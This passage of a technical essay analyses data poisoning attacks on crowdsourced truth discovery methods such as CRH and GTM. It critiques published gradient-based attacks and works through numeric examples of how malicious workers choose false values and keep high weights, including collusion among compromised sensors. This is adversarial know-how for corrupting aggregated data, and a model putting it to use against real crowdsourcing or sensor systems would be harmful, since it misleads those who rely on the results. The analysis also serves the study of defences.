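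A real server might not find either solution. If it starts with equal weights, its first estimate is 0.5. Both workers are then equally far from the estimate, so their weights stay equal and the procedure stops. But 0.5 is the maximum between the two minima, and the worst estimate in the interval. This is an exception to Ding and Xu's claim that alternating updates are guaranteed to reach a local optimum. The estimate of 0.5 is also unstable. If the server starts at 0.49 instead, the next three rounds give 0.47, 0.42 and 0.28, and it ends up favouring worker 1.

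The formal statement of the attack is therefore slightly inaccurate. It defines the estimates as minimising the CRH objective, but the server reports whatever its updates converge to, which depends on the initial weights. Near a tie, a tiny change in one false answer can also make the result jump. The result is usually more stable with larger crowds. Fang and colleagues tested an attacker who didn't know the server's initial weights. The server drew them at random between 2 and 3, the attacker assumed values between 1 and 3, and the attack remained about as effective.

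GTM has a similar structure. Substituting the best variances into its log posterior and changing the sign leaves, apart from constants and the prior on the true values,

Σ (a + 1 + n_u/2) log(2b + D_u)

which the server minimises. The logarithm flattens out as D_u grows, so this function isn't convex either, except close to the workers' answers. *Approximating Global Optimum for Probabilistic Truth Discovery* reduces a closely related model, with one variance per source, to the same kind of sum. It also gives an algorithm that comes as close to the optimum as desired in polynomial time.

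CRH has comparable guarantees if every worker answers every item. Ding and Xu prove that if the server tries each worker's answers as the estimates, at least one set gives an objective no more than twice the minimum. In the example with three temperatures, worker 1's answers give an objective of 24.0, and CRH reaches 23.9. Huang, Ding and Xu's algorithm in *Faster Algorithm for Truth Discovery via Range Cover* gets within any chosen percentage of the minimum, in time that grows roughly with the square of the number of workers.

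These guarantees make the lower-level problem more manageable, but they don't help the attacker much because they concern the objective value, not the estimates. In the two-worker case, estimates of 0 and 1 give the same objective value, and the attacker needs to know which one the server will report.

### Two to the power of sixty corners

Suppose the weights didn't react to the false answers at all. The estimate of item t would then be

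x̂_t = (Σ w_u y_ut + Σ w_v z_vt) / W_t

where y_ut is honest worker u's answer, and W_t is the total weight of everyone who answered the item. The estimate is a straight-line function of each false value, and its squared distance from x⁰_t is a parabola that opens upwards. A parabola of this kind is always highest at one end of an interval. If a false value lies inside its range, the attacker can therefore move it to one of the two ends without losing anything, and can repeat this for every other false value.

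The allowed ranges form a box with one dimension for each false value, and by this argument some corner is a best attack. With 60 targeted items and one malicious answer on each, the box has 2⁶⁰ corners, about 1.15 × 10¹⁸. A computer that checked a billion corners per second would need about 36 years to check them all.

With fixed weights, however, the attacker doesn't have to do this, because each false value affects only its own item. The attacker can choose the better end for each item separately, which takes 120 checks. This still works when an item has several malicious answers, since they all push in the same direction when placed at the same end. Prokopyev and Ralphs cite a result that minimising a quadratic function over a region with flat sides is NP-hard even if the function curves downwards in only one direction. The fixed-weight attack resembles such a problem but is easy to solve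 because it splits into one small problem per item.

The problem no longer splits into a separate problem for each item once the weights respond to the attack. A malicious worker has one weight for all items, so an extreme label on one item reduces that worker's influence on the others. Which end of the allowed range is best for one item can then depend on what the attacker does on the other items.

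Symmetry sometimes shortens the search. Malicious workers who answer the same items are interchangeable, so on a single item with four of them, only the number at the upper end matters, and 16 corners reduce to five cases. Across many items, the reduction is small. In the test with 30 cities, four malicious workers have 2¹²⁰ corners, and symmetry between the workers reduces that by a factor of at most 24. Interchangeable items would help more, but real items are rarely similar enough. If one malicious worker answered 60 items that had identical honest answers from the same people, the attacker would only have to decide how many to push upwards, which leaves 61 cases.

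### When the best value is inside the range

With responsive weights, it may not even be enough to check the corners. Suppose a GTM server estimates a single item, and six honest workers answer 14, 19, 20, 20, 21 and 26. With the same settings as in the earlier GTM example, the pre-attack estimate is 20. A worker at distance r from the estimate has a weight proportional to 1/(2 + r²), so the worker's pull on the estimate, the weight times the distance, is proportional to

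r/(2 + r²)

This rises until r = √2, about 1.4, and then falls. Beyond that point, the worker loses weight faster than the answer gains distance.

| Malicious answer | Estimate after the attack |
|---|---|
| 21 | 20.25 |
| 21.7 | 20.31 |
| 23 | 20.25 |
| 26 | 20.14 |

An answer of 21.7 moves the estimate more than twice as far as an answer of 26, at the upper end of the range, and the squared shift is about five times as large. An answer of 14, at the lower end, moves the estimate no further than 26 does, because the honest answers are symmetric. With a plain average, 26 would have been the best choice and would have raised the estimate to 20.86.

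CRH weights fall more slowly, so the turning point comes later. If the honest workers' weights stayed fixed and their total distance were S₀, a malicious worker with a total distance of r² would have a pull proportional to

r log((S₀ + r²)/r²)

Setting the derivative to zero shows that the peak occurs when the malicious worker accounts for about 20 percent of all workers' total distance. The same share applies when the worker pushes on several items and scales all the pushes by the same factor.

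Whether an attacker can reach that share depends on the data. In the emotion scores, each malicious worker gives about 15 answers, while the honest workers together give 7,000. Since the CRH server sums distances, 15 answers inside the allowed range will rarely make up a fifth of the total distance, and the ends of the range are probably still the best choice for most targeted items.

In the test with 30 cities, a malicious worker answers as many items as any honest source. With 16 honest sources, one malicious worker reaches a fifth of the total distance when its errors are about two standard deviations of the honest answers, and the ends of the range can easily lie that far out. Huang and colleagues argue that the poisoned values move outwards to the ends of the range, because a larger false value raises the estimate and a higher estimate favours a still larger false value. They leave out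 the weight the worker loses as its values move outwards, so the ends may not be the best values in this test.

### Exact methods

Optimisation researchers have two main ways to solve bi-level problems directly. One replaces the lower level with its optimality conditions, the equations that any solution must satisfy, so that only one level remains. For CRH, these conditions are the two update formulas. The emotion-score dataset would give 700 equations for the estimates and 42 for the weights of the honest and malicious workers. The attacker could pass these equations to a general-purpose solver, along with the limits on the false values.

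When the lower level is linear, this replacement is exact, but it brings back yes-or-no choices, because each of the follower's constraints either binds or doesn't. Solvers usually handle these choices with a very large constant. Prokopyev and Ralphs report that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can check whether a given constant is large enough, and that the constant known to be safe is impractically large.

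The CRH server has no inequality constraints, so it avoids this problem, but the equations also hold at points that aren't minima. In the two-worker case, they hold at the midpoint, where the objective is highest. Kleinert and colleagues describe another reformulation, which requires the follower's objective to be no higher than its lowest possible value. This excludes the midpoint, but the attacker would then need to know the lowest value for every possible set of false answers. The reformulation would also exclude a result that a server starting from equal weights would report.

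The other approach is branch and bound. The solver divides the possible choices into groups and calculates a limit on how good any choice in each group could be. It discards a group if the limit is worse than a solution it has already found, and otherwise divides the group again. Hansen, Jaumard and Savard grouped the choices by which of the follower's constraints bind, and solved linear problems with up to 250 leader variables and 150 follower variables.

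Exact methods have been hard to get right even for linear bilevel problems. Ben-Ayed and Blair (1990), in *Computational Difficulties of Bilevel Linear Programming*, used small examples to show that two published algorithms could miss the best solution.

Against CRH, a solver would have to divide the allowed ranges themselves, and cutting each of 60 ranges in half already produces 2⁶⁰ boxes. It could avoid searching most of them only with tight limits on the damage possible in each box. One limit is easy to get, because a weighted average of answers inside the allowed range stays inside it. For the made-up headline with a mean of 40 and a range from 10 to 85, no attack can shift the estimate by more than 45 points, so the squared shift is at most 2,025. But the largest squared shift one malicious worker can cause in a plain average of those ratings is 16.7, so a limit this loose would rule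 out almost no boxes.

Fang et al. and Huang et al. instead improve the false values step by step with a gradient method, which doesn't guarantee the best attack. A better search could therefore find larger shifts than the ones they report.

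## Projected gradient ascent step by step

Projected gradient ascent improves the false values in many small steps. At each step, the attacker calculates how a small change in each false value would affect the mean squared shift, then moves the value in the direction that increases it. If a value leaves its allowed range, the attacker moves it back to the nearest end. Huang et al. and Fang et al. use the same gradient for CRH.

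### The loop

An attacker with full knowledge can run the server's method on their own computer, so they can test false values before submitting any. The procedure is:

1. Run truth discovery on the honest answers alone and store the pre-attack estimates.
2. Pick starting values for the false answers.
3. Run truth discovery on the honest and false answers together until the estimates and weights settle.
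4. Calculate the gradient for each false value.
5. Multiply each gradient by a step size η and add it to the false value.
6. Move any value outside the allowed range to its nearest end.
7. Go back to step 3, and stop when the false values hardly change.

Each pass through the loop therefore contains a complete run of CRH or GTM. Huang and colleagues use a step size of 1. Their printed algorithm omits the projection in step 6, although their problem constrains values to the allowed range. Fang and colleagues include the projection in their printed algorithm and let the step size vary between passes, but they don't give its values.

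### The fixed-weight gradient

A false value z_vt changes the objective by changing the estimate x̂_t. The squared shift on item t is (x̂_t − x⁰_t)², whose slope with respect to x̂_t is 2(x̂_t − x⁰_t). The estimate is a weighted average, so if the weights stay the same, raising z_vt by one unit raises x̂_t by w_v/W_t. This is malicious worker v's share of the total weight on the item. Multiplying the two slopes gives the fixed-weight gradient for CRH:

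2(x̂_t − x⁰_t) × w_v/W_t

The made-up headline has ten honest ratings that average 40. If all weights are equal, a malicious answer of 62 raises the estimate to 42. The gradient is 2 × 2 × 1/11, or 0.36, so with a step size of 1 the next false value is 62.36.

For GTM, the weights are the inverse variances, and the prior on the true values adds a term to the denominator:

2(x̂_t − x⁰_t) × (1/σ_v²) / (1/σ0² + Σ 1/σ_u²)

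The sum runs over everyone who answered the item, including the malicious workers.

Strictly, these are gradients of the sum of the squared shifts. Fang and colleagues define the objective as an average over the targeted items but omit the division when they calculate the gradient. With 60 targeted items, dividing would make every step 60 times smaller without changing its direction.

### Do the false values reach the ends of the range?

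Weights are positive, so the sign of the gradient depends only on whether the estimate is above or below its pre-attack value. If the estimate is above, the false value increases and pulls the estimate higher. Nothing in the formula can make the attacker stop attacking an item and return to the consensus. The false value reverses direction and moves toward the other end of the range only if the estimate crosses its pre-attack value, which can happen when the honest workers' weights change.

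Huang and colleagues expect the false values to move to the ends of their ranges. Fang and colleagues instead write that their attack "abandons some targeted items" on which it has little chance of increasing the error. The malicious workers then look more like honest ones and keep more weight for the remaining items. *Blackbox Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing* likewise describes the CRH and GTM attacks as extending the idea of agreeing with honest workers where the result is unlikely to change.

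The two accounts contradict each other about where the same gradient leads. Huang and colleagues' account follows from the formula if the loop runs long enough, but some values can take so long to move that they appear abandoned.

To see why, suppose a single malicious worker holds a constant share s of the weight on an item. The shift is s times the gap between the false value and the honest average, so each step multiplies the gap by 1 + 2ηs². In the headline example, s is 1/11, and a step size of 1 widens the gap by about 1.65 percent per step. A false value that starts 20 points above the average reaches the upper end of the range, 85, after 50 steps. One that starts 1 point above needs 233 steps. After 50 it is only 2.3 points above, so an attacker who stopped there would submit an answer close to the consensus.

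Since the growth depends on s², halving the malicious worker's share makes the gap grow about a quarter as fast. The values that lag most are therefore on items where the attacker has the least influence, and this pattern can look deliberate. Values can also stay near the consensus because the honest answers nearly agree. If everyone rates a headline between 38 and 42, even a rating at the end of that range is close to the average.

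Fang and colleagues' experiments provide some indirect evidence of early stopping. Their method did more damage than a "maximum attack", in which every malicious worker reports the upper end of the range, and it left the malicious workers with higher weights. If all of their method's values had reached the ends of the range, the two attacks would have differed only in which end they used for each item. The choice of end could still explain part of the difference in results, and Fang and colleagues report neither the final false values nor the stopping rule.

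The idea of sacrificing items makes more sense for categorical labels, where it originated. In Miao and colleagues' attack on CRH, an item counts as a success only if its leading answer changes. They replace this all-or-nothing score with a steep S-shaped curve, which is almost flat unless the leading answer is close to changing. At the start of the attack in their setting, the slope is about 2 for an item whose leading answer is ahead by 0.1, before multiplying by the malicious worker's share. With a lead of 0.5, the slope is less than a billionth. They also start the false answers at the pre-attack results, so the malicious workers stay with the majority on hopeless items.

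The squared shift has no such flat region. Its slope is zero only where the estimate hasn't moved, and the curve gets steeper as the estimate moves away.

### The effect on the weights

The fixed-weight gradient leaves out the response of the weights. In CRH, moving a false value changes both the total distance S and the worker's own distance D_v in the weight formula, log(S/D_v). With the estimates held still for the moment, the slope of the malicious worker's weight is

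2(z_vt − x̂_t)(1/S − 1/D_v)

The second bracket is negative because D_v is smaller than S, so when the malicious worker moves away from the estimate on one item, they lose weight on every item. Every other worker's weight rises by 2(z_vt − x̂_t)/S per unit moved, because the total distance grows while their own distances stay the same.

In GTM, the workers' weights don't share a total distance, so changing the malicious worker's answer z_vt doesn't affect the other workers' weights until the estimates change. The malicious worker's own weight, 1/σ_v², has a slope of −2(z_vt − x̂_t)/((2b + D_v)σ_v²) with respect to z_vt.

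Leaving out these terms can make the loop lower its own objective. In the earlier GTM example with six honest workers, the best malicious answer was 21.7. If the attacker starts at 21, the fixed-weight gradient is positive there and still positive at 21.7, so the false value keeps rising to the end of the range, where the squared shift is only about a fifth of its peak. Saving the best values found so far would prevent this loss, but both published algorithms return the last ones.

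The missing terms also show when giving up on an item would pay. To keep the calculation simple, suppose the malicious worker's share is small on every item and the honest workers' weights don't change. Write s_t for the share on item t. Moving further out on that item then raises the objective only if

s_t² > (2/w_v)(1 − D_v/S) × the average of s²

where the average runs over the items that the malicious worker answers and gives more weight to those with larger gaps. If the share is the same everywhere, the condition becomes w_v > 2(1 − D_v/S). It holds until the malicious worker accounts for about 20 percent of the total distance, which is the turning point found earlier for CRH.

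If the shares differ, the attacker should treat the items differently. Suppose a malicious worker with a weight of 3 has a 10 percent share on half of the items and a 5 percent share on the rest, with equal gaps. The right-hand side is then about 0.0040. The squared share is 0.0100 on the first half, which is above that value, so the worker should push further there. On the second half it is 0.0025, which is below it, so the worker should move back towards the consensus. Fang and colleagues' description therefore fits a good attack on CRH, but the gradient they print lacks the terms that would produce it.

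The objective can also reward false answers for staying near the consensus. *Attack under Disguise* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2018) does this for yes-or-no labels and the Dawid-Skene model, which estimates how often each worker answers correctly. Its objective adds the malicious workers' estimated reliability to the number of changed labels. The paper also holds the model's parameters fixed when calculating the gradient for the changed labels, but the reliability term still pulls false labels towards the answer that is likely under the model.

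Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, use a similar trade-off for regression models. They subtract a penalty for suspicious-looking poisoned data points. As they increase the penalty's weight, the best poisoned points move gradually from the edge of the allowed region into the normal data. Neither the 2019 nor the 2021 attack on numeric truth discovery has a term like this.

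### The full gradient

The full gradient must include a chain of effects. A false value changes the weights, which change the estimates, which change everyone's distances and so the weights again. Implicit differentiation sums all these effects at once.

Let Φ(x, z) stand for one round of CRH. It takes the current estimates x and the false values z, computes the weights, and returns new weighted averages. When the server has converged, another round changes nothing, so x = Φ(x, z). Differentiating both sides with respect to z gives

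dx/dz = (I − Φ_x)⁻¹ Φ_z

Here Φ_x and Φ_z are the tables of slopes of Φ with respect to the estimates and the false values, and I is the identity matrix. The full gradient of the summed squared shift is then

2(x̂ − x⁰)ᵀ (I − Φ_x)⁻¹ Φ_z

with the shifts on items outside T set to zero. For CRH, the entry of Φ_z for the effect of z_vt on item i is

[w_v/W_t if i = t] + (1/W_i) Σ_u (y_ui − x̂_i) × ∂w_u/∂z_vt

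The sum covers everyone who answered item i, and for a malicious worker y_ui means the false value. The slopes of the weights are those given above. The entry of Φ_x for the effect of estimate j on item i is

(1/W_i) Σ_u (y_ui − x̂_i) × ∂w_u/∂x_j

where ∂w_u/∂x_j = 2(y_uj − x̂_j)/D_u − (2/S) Σ_k (y_kj − x̂_j). The first part is zero if worker u didn't answer item j.

The fixed-weight gradient keeps only the term in square brackets and treats Φ_x as zero. The full gradient takes only modest extra computation. Each round of CRH depends on the previous estimates only through the weights, so the attacker can reduce the system from 700 equations, one per emotion score, to one per worker, or 42 including the four malicious workers. Solving this smaller system once gives the gradient for every false value.

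The formula fails if I − Φ_x has no inverse. This can happen where a tiny change in one answer makes the server switch from one solution to another. *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence* describes a different failure, in models whose constraints put kinks in the solution. In its example, the lower level returns the absolute value of the attacker's choice, which has no derivative at zero. CRH's constraint on the weights doesn't cause this problem, because the logarithmic formula is smooth and its weights satisfy the constraint.

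Alternatively, the attacker can differentiate through the server's iterations by recording each round of truth discovery and applying the chain rule backwards from the final estimates to the false values. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues use this method, called reverse-mode differentiation, because implicit differentiation requires training the victim's model to convergence. They stop the inner training after a limited number of iterations, accept an approximate gradient, and then take a projected step, as the attacks on truth discovery do.

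*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025) computes gradients through an entire training run and uses them for projected gradient ascent on poisoned training data. Differentiating CRH takes far less computation, since each round consists of two short formulas. Differentiating through the iterations also helps when CRH has several solutions, because it gives the gradient for the solution that the server reaches from its own starting weights.

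### A fifth worker joins the four

Suppose a malicious fifth worker joins the four honest workers in the earlier temperature example and answers all three items, so α is 20 percent. The allowed ranges are 19 to 24 for item A, 26 to 31 for item B and 24 to 30 for item C. The corner (24, 26, 30) is farthest from the pre-attack estimates and matches the answers of worker 4, the unreliable one.

The ascent starts at (22, 28, 27.5), halfway between the answers of workers 1 and 4. After CRH converges, the fifth worker has 15.6 percent of the weight and has shifted the estimates by 0.33, −0.45 and 0.54. The fixed-weight gradients are 0.10, −0.14 and 0.17. With a step size of 1, the next false values are 22.10, 27.86 and 27.67. The gradients keep the same signs from then on, and the loop reaches the corner after roughly 30 steps.

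| Fifth worker's answers | Fifth worker's weight | Item A | Item B | Item C | Mean squared shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.02 | 29.97 | 25.03 | 0 |
| 22, 28, 27.5 | 1.96 | 20.35 | 29.52 | 25.58 | 0.20 |
| 24, 26, 30 | 0.79 | 20.43 | 29.43 | 25.70 | 0.30 |
| 19, 31, 24 | 3.58 | 19.83 | 30.21 | 24.80 | 0.05 |

Here the corner gives a higher objective value than the interior point, unlike in the GTM example. The improvement of 0.10 is less than half of what the fixed-weight gradient implies over the same path, because the fifth worker's weight falls from 1.96 to 0.79.

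The corner is the better attack only because of worker 4. On item C, the malicious worker's answer of 27.5 raises the estimate by 0.39 degrees relative to worker 1's answer of 25, and worker 4 adds another 0.13. At the corner, the malicious worker and worker 4 each contribute 0.31. The malicious worker's large errors increase the total distance, so worker 4 accounts for a smaller part of it and gets a weight of 0.79, up from 0.10 before the attack. An attacker can thus gain by making a bad honest worker look better by comparison, and the fixed-weight gradient omits this effect too.

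At one interior point, the attack exploits the infinite weight that CRH gives to a worker who matches the estimates exactly. Suppose the fifth worker answers 21, 29 and 26.25, the plain averages of the honest answers. A server that starts with equal weights computes these same values as its first estimates. If it applies the formula literally, the estimates stay at the false answers, and the mean squared shift is 1.13, almost four times that of the corner. If the server adds even a tiny constant to every distance, the estimates drift back to about 20.24, 29.68 and 25.39, and the shift falls to 0.09.

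### Starting points and local optima

The last row of the table shows a run from a bad starting point. If the fifth worker begins at (19, 31, 24), the estimates for items A and C fall and the one for item B rises. The gradient pushes each false value further in the same direction, but all three are already at the ends of their ranges, so the loop stops immediately. The mean squared shift is 0.05, about a sixth of the shift at the corner (24, 26, 30).

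When the gradient's signs don't change, the starting point determines which end of its allowed range each false value eventually reaches. The gradient steps affect only how fast it gets there. The loop doesn't compare the attack objective at the two ends.

Starting exactly at the pre-attack estimates is worse. The malicious workers then agree perfectly with the result from the honest workers, so the estimates can stay where they are, and every shift and every gradient is zero. The full gradient is zero too, because it contains the same factor, x̂ − x⁰. The attacker is at the minimum of the function they want to maximise. On a real computer, rounding errors might eventually push the values away, but they would also determine the directions.

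The published algorithms include no instructions for avoiding this. Huang and colleagues have a line that initialises the false values but give no numbers. Fang and colleagues initialise the workers' weights but don't specify starting false values, and their test with random initial weights, described earlier, doesn't cover them either. Anyone who reproduces either attack has to choose a starting point, which can change the result.

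With numeric labels, an attacker who started at the pre-attack results would be stuck, because the gradient there is zero. Miao and colleagues can start there because their S-shaped objective still has a slope at that point. *Attack under Disguise* allows random or preset starting labels, and *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* begins with clean training samples. For numeric labels, random starting points inside the allowed ranges would avoid the zero gradient, and several restarts would let the attacker compare more than one set of directions.

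*A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt, 2026) uses restarts in this way to attack a standard yes-or-no classifier by adding training examples. The method runs a local solver from five random starts and keeps the best result. All five runs together took less than a second on average for seven of the eight datasets. The attacks usually made the classifier less accurate, but the method doesn't guarantee that they are the strongest possible.

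Costa and colleagues also tried to find the best attack with a global solver, but in 128 runs it never proved within an hour that its answer was optimal. Even with their improved formulation, the best attack could still score higher than the one found, by up to 4 to 78 percent depending on the dataset and the number of poisoned examples. The classifier's lower-level problem is easier than CRH's because it has a single best solution for any training set, while CRH's can have several. Fang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues report neither restarts nor an upper limit on the possible damage.

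## How malicious workers keep a high weight

A worker who reports an extreme value on every item usually loses the influence needed to change any item's estimate. *Secure Data Aggregation Technique for Wireless Sensor Networks* (Rezvani, Ignjatovic and colleagues, 2013) shows this with ten temperature sensors. Eight honest sensors read between 19.01 and 20.42 degrees and average 19.79. Two compromised sensors report 13.20 and 13.56, which lowers the plain average of all ten to 18.51.

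The server then runs an iterative filter, which works much like truth discovery. It weights each sensor by the reciprocal of its squared distance from the current estimate, computes a new estimate and repeats. The estimate rises back to 19.45. Both compromised sensors end up with weights below 0.3, while every honest sensor has a weight above 10.

An attacker can keep malicious workers' weights high by having them agree with the consensus on some items, having them answer only a few items, or using some of them to make another malicious worker look accurate.

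### Agreeing on items the attacker can't win

Miao and colleagues worked out selective agreement for categorical answers. In their version of CRH, the estimate for a question is a list of weighted vote shares, one for each option. A worker's answer is a list with a 1 for the chosen option and zeros elsewhere, and the worker's distance is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists.

In the paper's example, workers with equal weights split 100 to 2 on a question. Voting for the losing answer would add 1.92 to a worker's distance, while voting for the leading answer would add only 0.0008. Malicious workers who voted for the losing answer would lose weight without changing the result.

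On a question split 53 to 47, a vote for the runner-up adds 0.56 to the worker's distance and a vote for the leader adds 0.44. Voting against the leader therefore adds little extra distance, and a handful of votes can change the result. Suppose a malicious worker answers five of these close questions and five lopsided ones. Always voting for the runner-up gives a total distance of 12.4, but voting for the leader on the lopsided questions reduces it to 2.8. If the crowd's total distance stays about the same, the worker's CRH weight rises by log(12.4/2.8), or about 1.5.

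Instead of counting overturned answers, Miao and colleagues score each question on the S-shaped curve described earlier, a sigmoid. If the leading answer is ahead of the runner-up by a share g before the attack and by h afterwards, the question scores

1 / (1 + exp(100gh))

where h is negative if the runner-up has overtaken it. For a question with an initial lead of 0.5, cutting the lead to 0.1 raises the score from practically zero to 0.007. Putting the runner-up ahead by 0.1 raises it to 0.993.

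The curve approximates the count less well when the vote is close. With an initial lead of 0.02, the score is already 0.49 before the attack, and it rises only to 0.55 if the runner-up finishes ahead by 0.1. Miao and colleagues report both this score and the actual share of changed answers.

The researchers tested the attack on 30 phone users, who chose which of 19 four-option trivia questions to answer. When each malicious worker answered ten random questions, the optimised attack needed a malicious fraction of less than 12 percent to change a fifth of the results, compared with about 21 percent when malicious workers always voted for the runner-up. With the malicious fraction fixed at 10 percent, the optimised attack needed ten questions per malicious worker to change a fifth of the results, while the runner-up attack needed 18. At 3 percent, the two attacks performed about equally because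 so few workers could change little with either.

In a harder version, the attacker had to make the server output particular answers, which sometimes had very little support from honest workers. The optimised attack usually needed one or two fewer malicious workers than an attack that simply voted for those answers.

Miao and colleagues also compared the workers' weights when six malicious workers joined the crowd. In the attack that aimed only to change answers, the workers using the optimised strategy had high weights relative to those of the honest users. Workers who always voted for the runner-up had very low weights.

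Constant disagreement is even less useful against the Dawid-Skene model, which Miao and colleagues attack in *Attack under Disguise*. For yes-or-no labels, this model estimates how often each worker answers yes when the true label is yes, and how often they answer no when it is no. If both rates are 0.9, a yes from that worker multiplies the odds of a true yes by 0.9/0.1, or 9. If both are 0.1, a yes divides the odds by 9, so the server effectively reverses the worker's answers.

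Under this formula, workers who always disagree would help the server, although Miao and colleagues describe them as unable to make a difference. Random answers have almost no influence because they lead to rates near 0.5. A malicious worker who agrees with the consensus on 80 percent of items of each kind has rates of about 0.8, and each of their lies shifts the odds by a factor of 4.

The attacker tries both to change labels and to keep the malicious workers' reliability high. A lie that changes the server's estimate does not lower their reliability, because the server then counts it as a correct answer. The honest workers who gave the other label look less reliable as a result.

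The researchers tested this attack on three collections of labels. In one, workers judged whether the smiles in 2,134 face images showed real enjoyment. When 27 percent of the workers were malicious, the attack changed nearly half of the results, while random or always-opposite labels had little effect. Two malicious workers who labelled 250 images each could change more than a tenth of the results.

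The attack was much weaker on 1,000 tweets with 20 labels each, where it changed at most 2 percent of the results. The malicious workers still had high estimated rates in all three collections when they made up 5 percent of the crowd.

Agreeing with other workers on some items helps a malicious worker less when labels are numeric. A false number moves the estimate only part of the way, so the worker's label remains some distance from the estimate even when the attack succeeds. If the worker has the same small share s of the weight on every item, the total damage, measured as the sum of the squared shifts in the estimates, is roughly s² times the worker's total squared distance from the estimates. A worker who is 10 points off on each of 15 items has a total squared distance of 1,500. Being 38.7 points off on one item and agreeing on the other 14 gives about the same total, and so the same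 weight and the same damage. Agreeing on some items therefore helps only if the attacker has more influence on the others.

### Giving only a few answers

The version of the CRH rule in Fang and colleagues' paper sums each worker's distances, so a malicious worker can also keep a high weight by answering few items.

At a malicious fraction of 10 percent, each malicious worker in the emotion scores gives about 15 answers, while the average honest worker gives about 184. A malicious worker can therefore have about 12 times the squared error per item, or 3.5 times the typical error, and still match an average honest worker's weight. Fang and colleagues don't make this calculation, which is based on the published settings.

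The advantage may be large enough for a malicious worker to keep a high weight even while always giving extreme answers. Suppose honest answers are normally distributed with the same variance for every worker. The squared distance of the highest of ten such answers from the mean is 2.7 times the variance on average. A malicious worker who gives the highest honest answer on all 15 items would then have a total squared distance of about 41 times the variance, compared with 184 times for an honest worker.

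Under the printed rule, this malicious worker would get a weight of about 5.2 and each honest worker 3.7. On an item with ten honest answers, the malicious answer would hold 12.4 percent of the weight, compared with 9.1 percent in a plain average.

If the server averaged each worker's distances, as Li and colleagues advise, the malicious worker's share would fall to 6.9 percent, and the squared shift would be less than a third as large.

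This strategy is much more limited under GTM, because GTM divides by the number of answers plus a constant from the prior. With the earlier settings of a = b = 1 and an honest error variance of 1, a malicious worker with 15 answers could have only about 1.1 times the honest squared error per item before looking less reliable than an honest worker. A worker who always gave the highest honest answer would have an estimated variance of 2.2, compared with 1.0 for an honest worker.

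Miao and colleagues also used summed distances, but a short record didn't protect the malicious workers who always voted for the runner-up in the trivia experiment. These workers had very low weights even when they answered only five questions. Honest users could answer at most 19, so the difference in record length was small, and a single vote against a strong majority can add thousands of times as much distance as a vote with it.

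### Making one colluder look accurate

In the collusion attack that Rezvani and colleagues designed, the malicious workers play different roles. The attacker again controls two sensors that report 13.20 and 13.56 degrees, but now also takes over one of the eight honest sensors and makes it report 18.4546, the average of the other nine readings. The plain average of all ten readings is therefore also about 18.4546.

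A server that starts with equal weights computes this average as its first estimate. The sensor that reported the same value then looks almost perfectly accurate, and its reciprocal weight jumps to about 625 million, while no honest sensor gets more than 1.01. The estimate stays at 18.45, which is 1.45 degrees below the average of the seven honest sensors. The two low sensors have almost no weight by then, but they have already pulled down the first average.

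The logarithm in CRH makes this attack much weaker. The next table shows the weights that three weighting rules compute from the first average of the same ten readings. Under the linear rule, a sensor's weight falls in proportion to its squared distance and reaches zero for the farthest sensor.

| Weighting rule | Weight of the sensor reporting the average | Highest honest weight | Final estimate |
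|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal | 625,000,000 | 1.01 | 18.45 |
| CRH logarithm | 24.5 | 4.2 | 19.55 |
| Linear | 1.00 | 0.96 | 19.64 |

The reciprocal row comes from Rezvani and colleagues' trace, and the other two rows are calculations from the formulas. Under CRH, the colluding sensor gets 48 percent of the weight at first, which isn't enough to hold the estimate in place. As the estimate moves towards the honest readings, the colluder's distance from it grows and its weight falls. CRH is fully vulnerable only if the colluder matches the first estimate exactly and the server has no safeguard against infinite weights.

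Rezvani and colleagues found a similar trade-off in simulations with 20 sensors and 400 readings per sensor. The reciprocal rule withstood simple outliers well but was highly vulnerable to collusion. The linear rule did better against collusion, though its errors were still much larger than without an attack. Simple outliers distorted its estimates badly. A rule that sharply cuts the weight of distant sensors also gives enormous weight to a sensor that matches the current estimate.

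GTM also uses reciprocals as weights, but its prior limits them. With a = b = 1, the maximum weight rises from 2.5 after one perfect match to 202 after 400, while an honest sensor with an error variance of 1 would have a weight of about 1. The prior therefore protects well against this attack when workers give few answers but poorly when they give many.

The attack also depends on values outside the allowed range. If the two low sensors could not report below 19.45, the lowest honest reading, the sensor reporting the average would have to report 19.80. The attack would then pull the result only 0.10 degrees below the honest average. At best for the attacker, this kind of collusion cancels the protection from the weights and does as much damage as is possible against a plain average.

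### Higher weights than honest workers

Fang and colleagues measured the workers' weights and variances when malicious workers made up 20 percent of the crowd, and rescaled the scores to range from 0 to 1. Under their full-knowledge attack, the malicious workers had higher CRH weights and lower GTM variances than the honest workers.

The rescaled scores show the order of the workers but not how much their influence differed. If the lowest and highest weights were 3.6 and 3.7, for example, they would still appear as 0 and 1. Fang and colleagues conclude that the malicious workers are hard to distinguish by these scores. But if their weights were consistently higher than everyone else's, that would distinguish them.

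Workers' short answer records could explain the CRH result. The simulated data come from 500 artificial workers, and the weather data are forecasts for 88 US cities. When 20 percent of workers are malicious, the published settings give roughly the following numbers of answers per worker.

| Data | Honest worker | Malicious worker | Squared error per item that gives equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
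| Simulated | 100 | 10 | 10 times the honest error |
| Emotion scores | 184 | 13 | 14 times |
| Weather | 6,164 | 80 | 77 times |

These ratios apply only if the server used the printed sum and the malicious workers answered only targeted items. Short records can't explain why the optimised attack did more damage than the maximum attack, since the malicious workers give equally few answers in both. They also don't easily explain the low GTM variances, unless the prior was strong enough to outweigh the malicious workers' errors. Fang and colleagues don't report the prior's settings.

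Rezvani and colleagues' form of collusion is an unlikely explanation. The fixed-weight gradient pushes all malicious workers on an item in the same direction, so it wouldn't assign one of them to report the average. Malicious workers who give the same answer support each other slightly. In the emotion data, each targeted item gets two malicious answers and ten honest ones. If the weights are equal, two identical malicious answers move the estimate a sixth of the way towards themselves, which reduces their squared distance from it by about 30 percent.

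Fang and colleagues attribute the malicious workers' high weights and low variances to agreement with the honest workers, which could explain both. Their gradient doesn't reward agreement, but if the loop stopped early, false values that started near the consensus would still be close to it, and the malicious workers would look reliable under both methods. Separating this effect from that of short records would require inspecting the final false values and recomputing the CRH weights with averaged distances.

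## How much error a small malicious fraction causes

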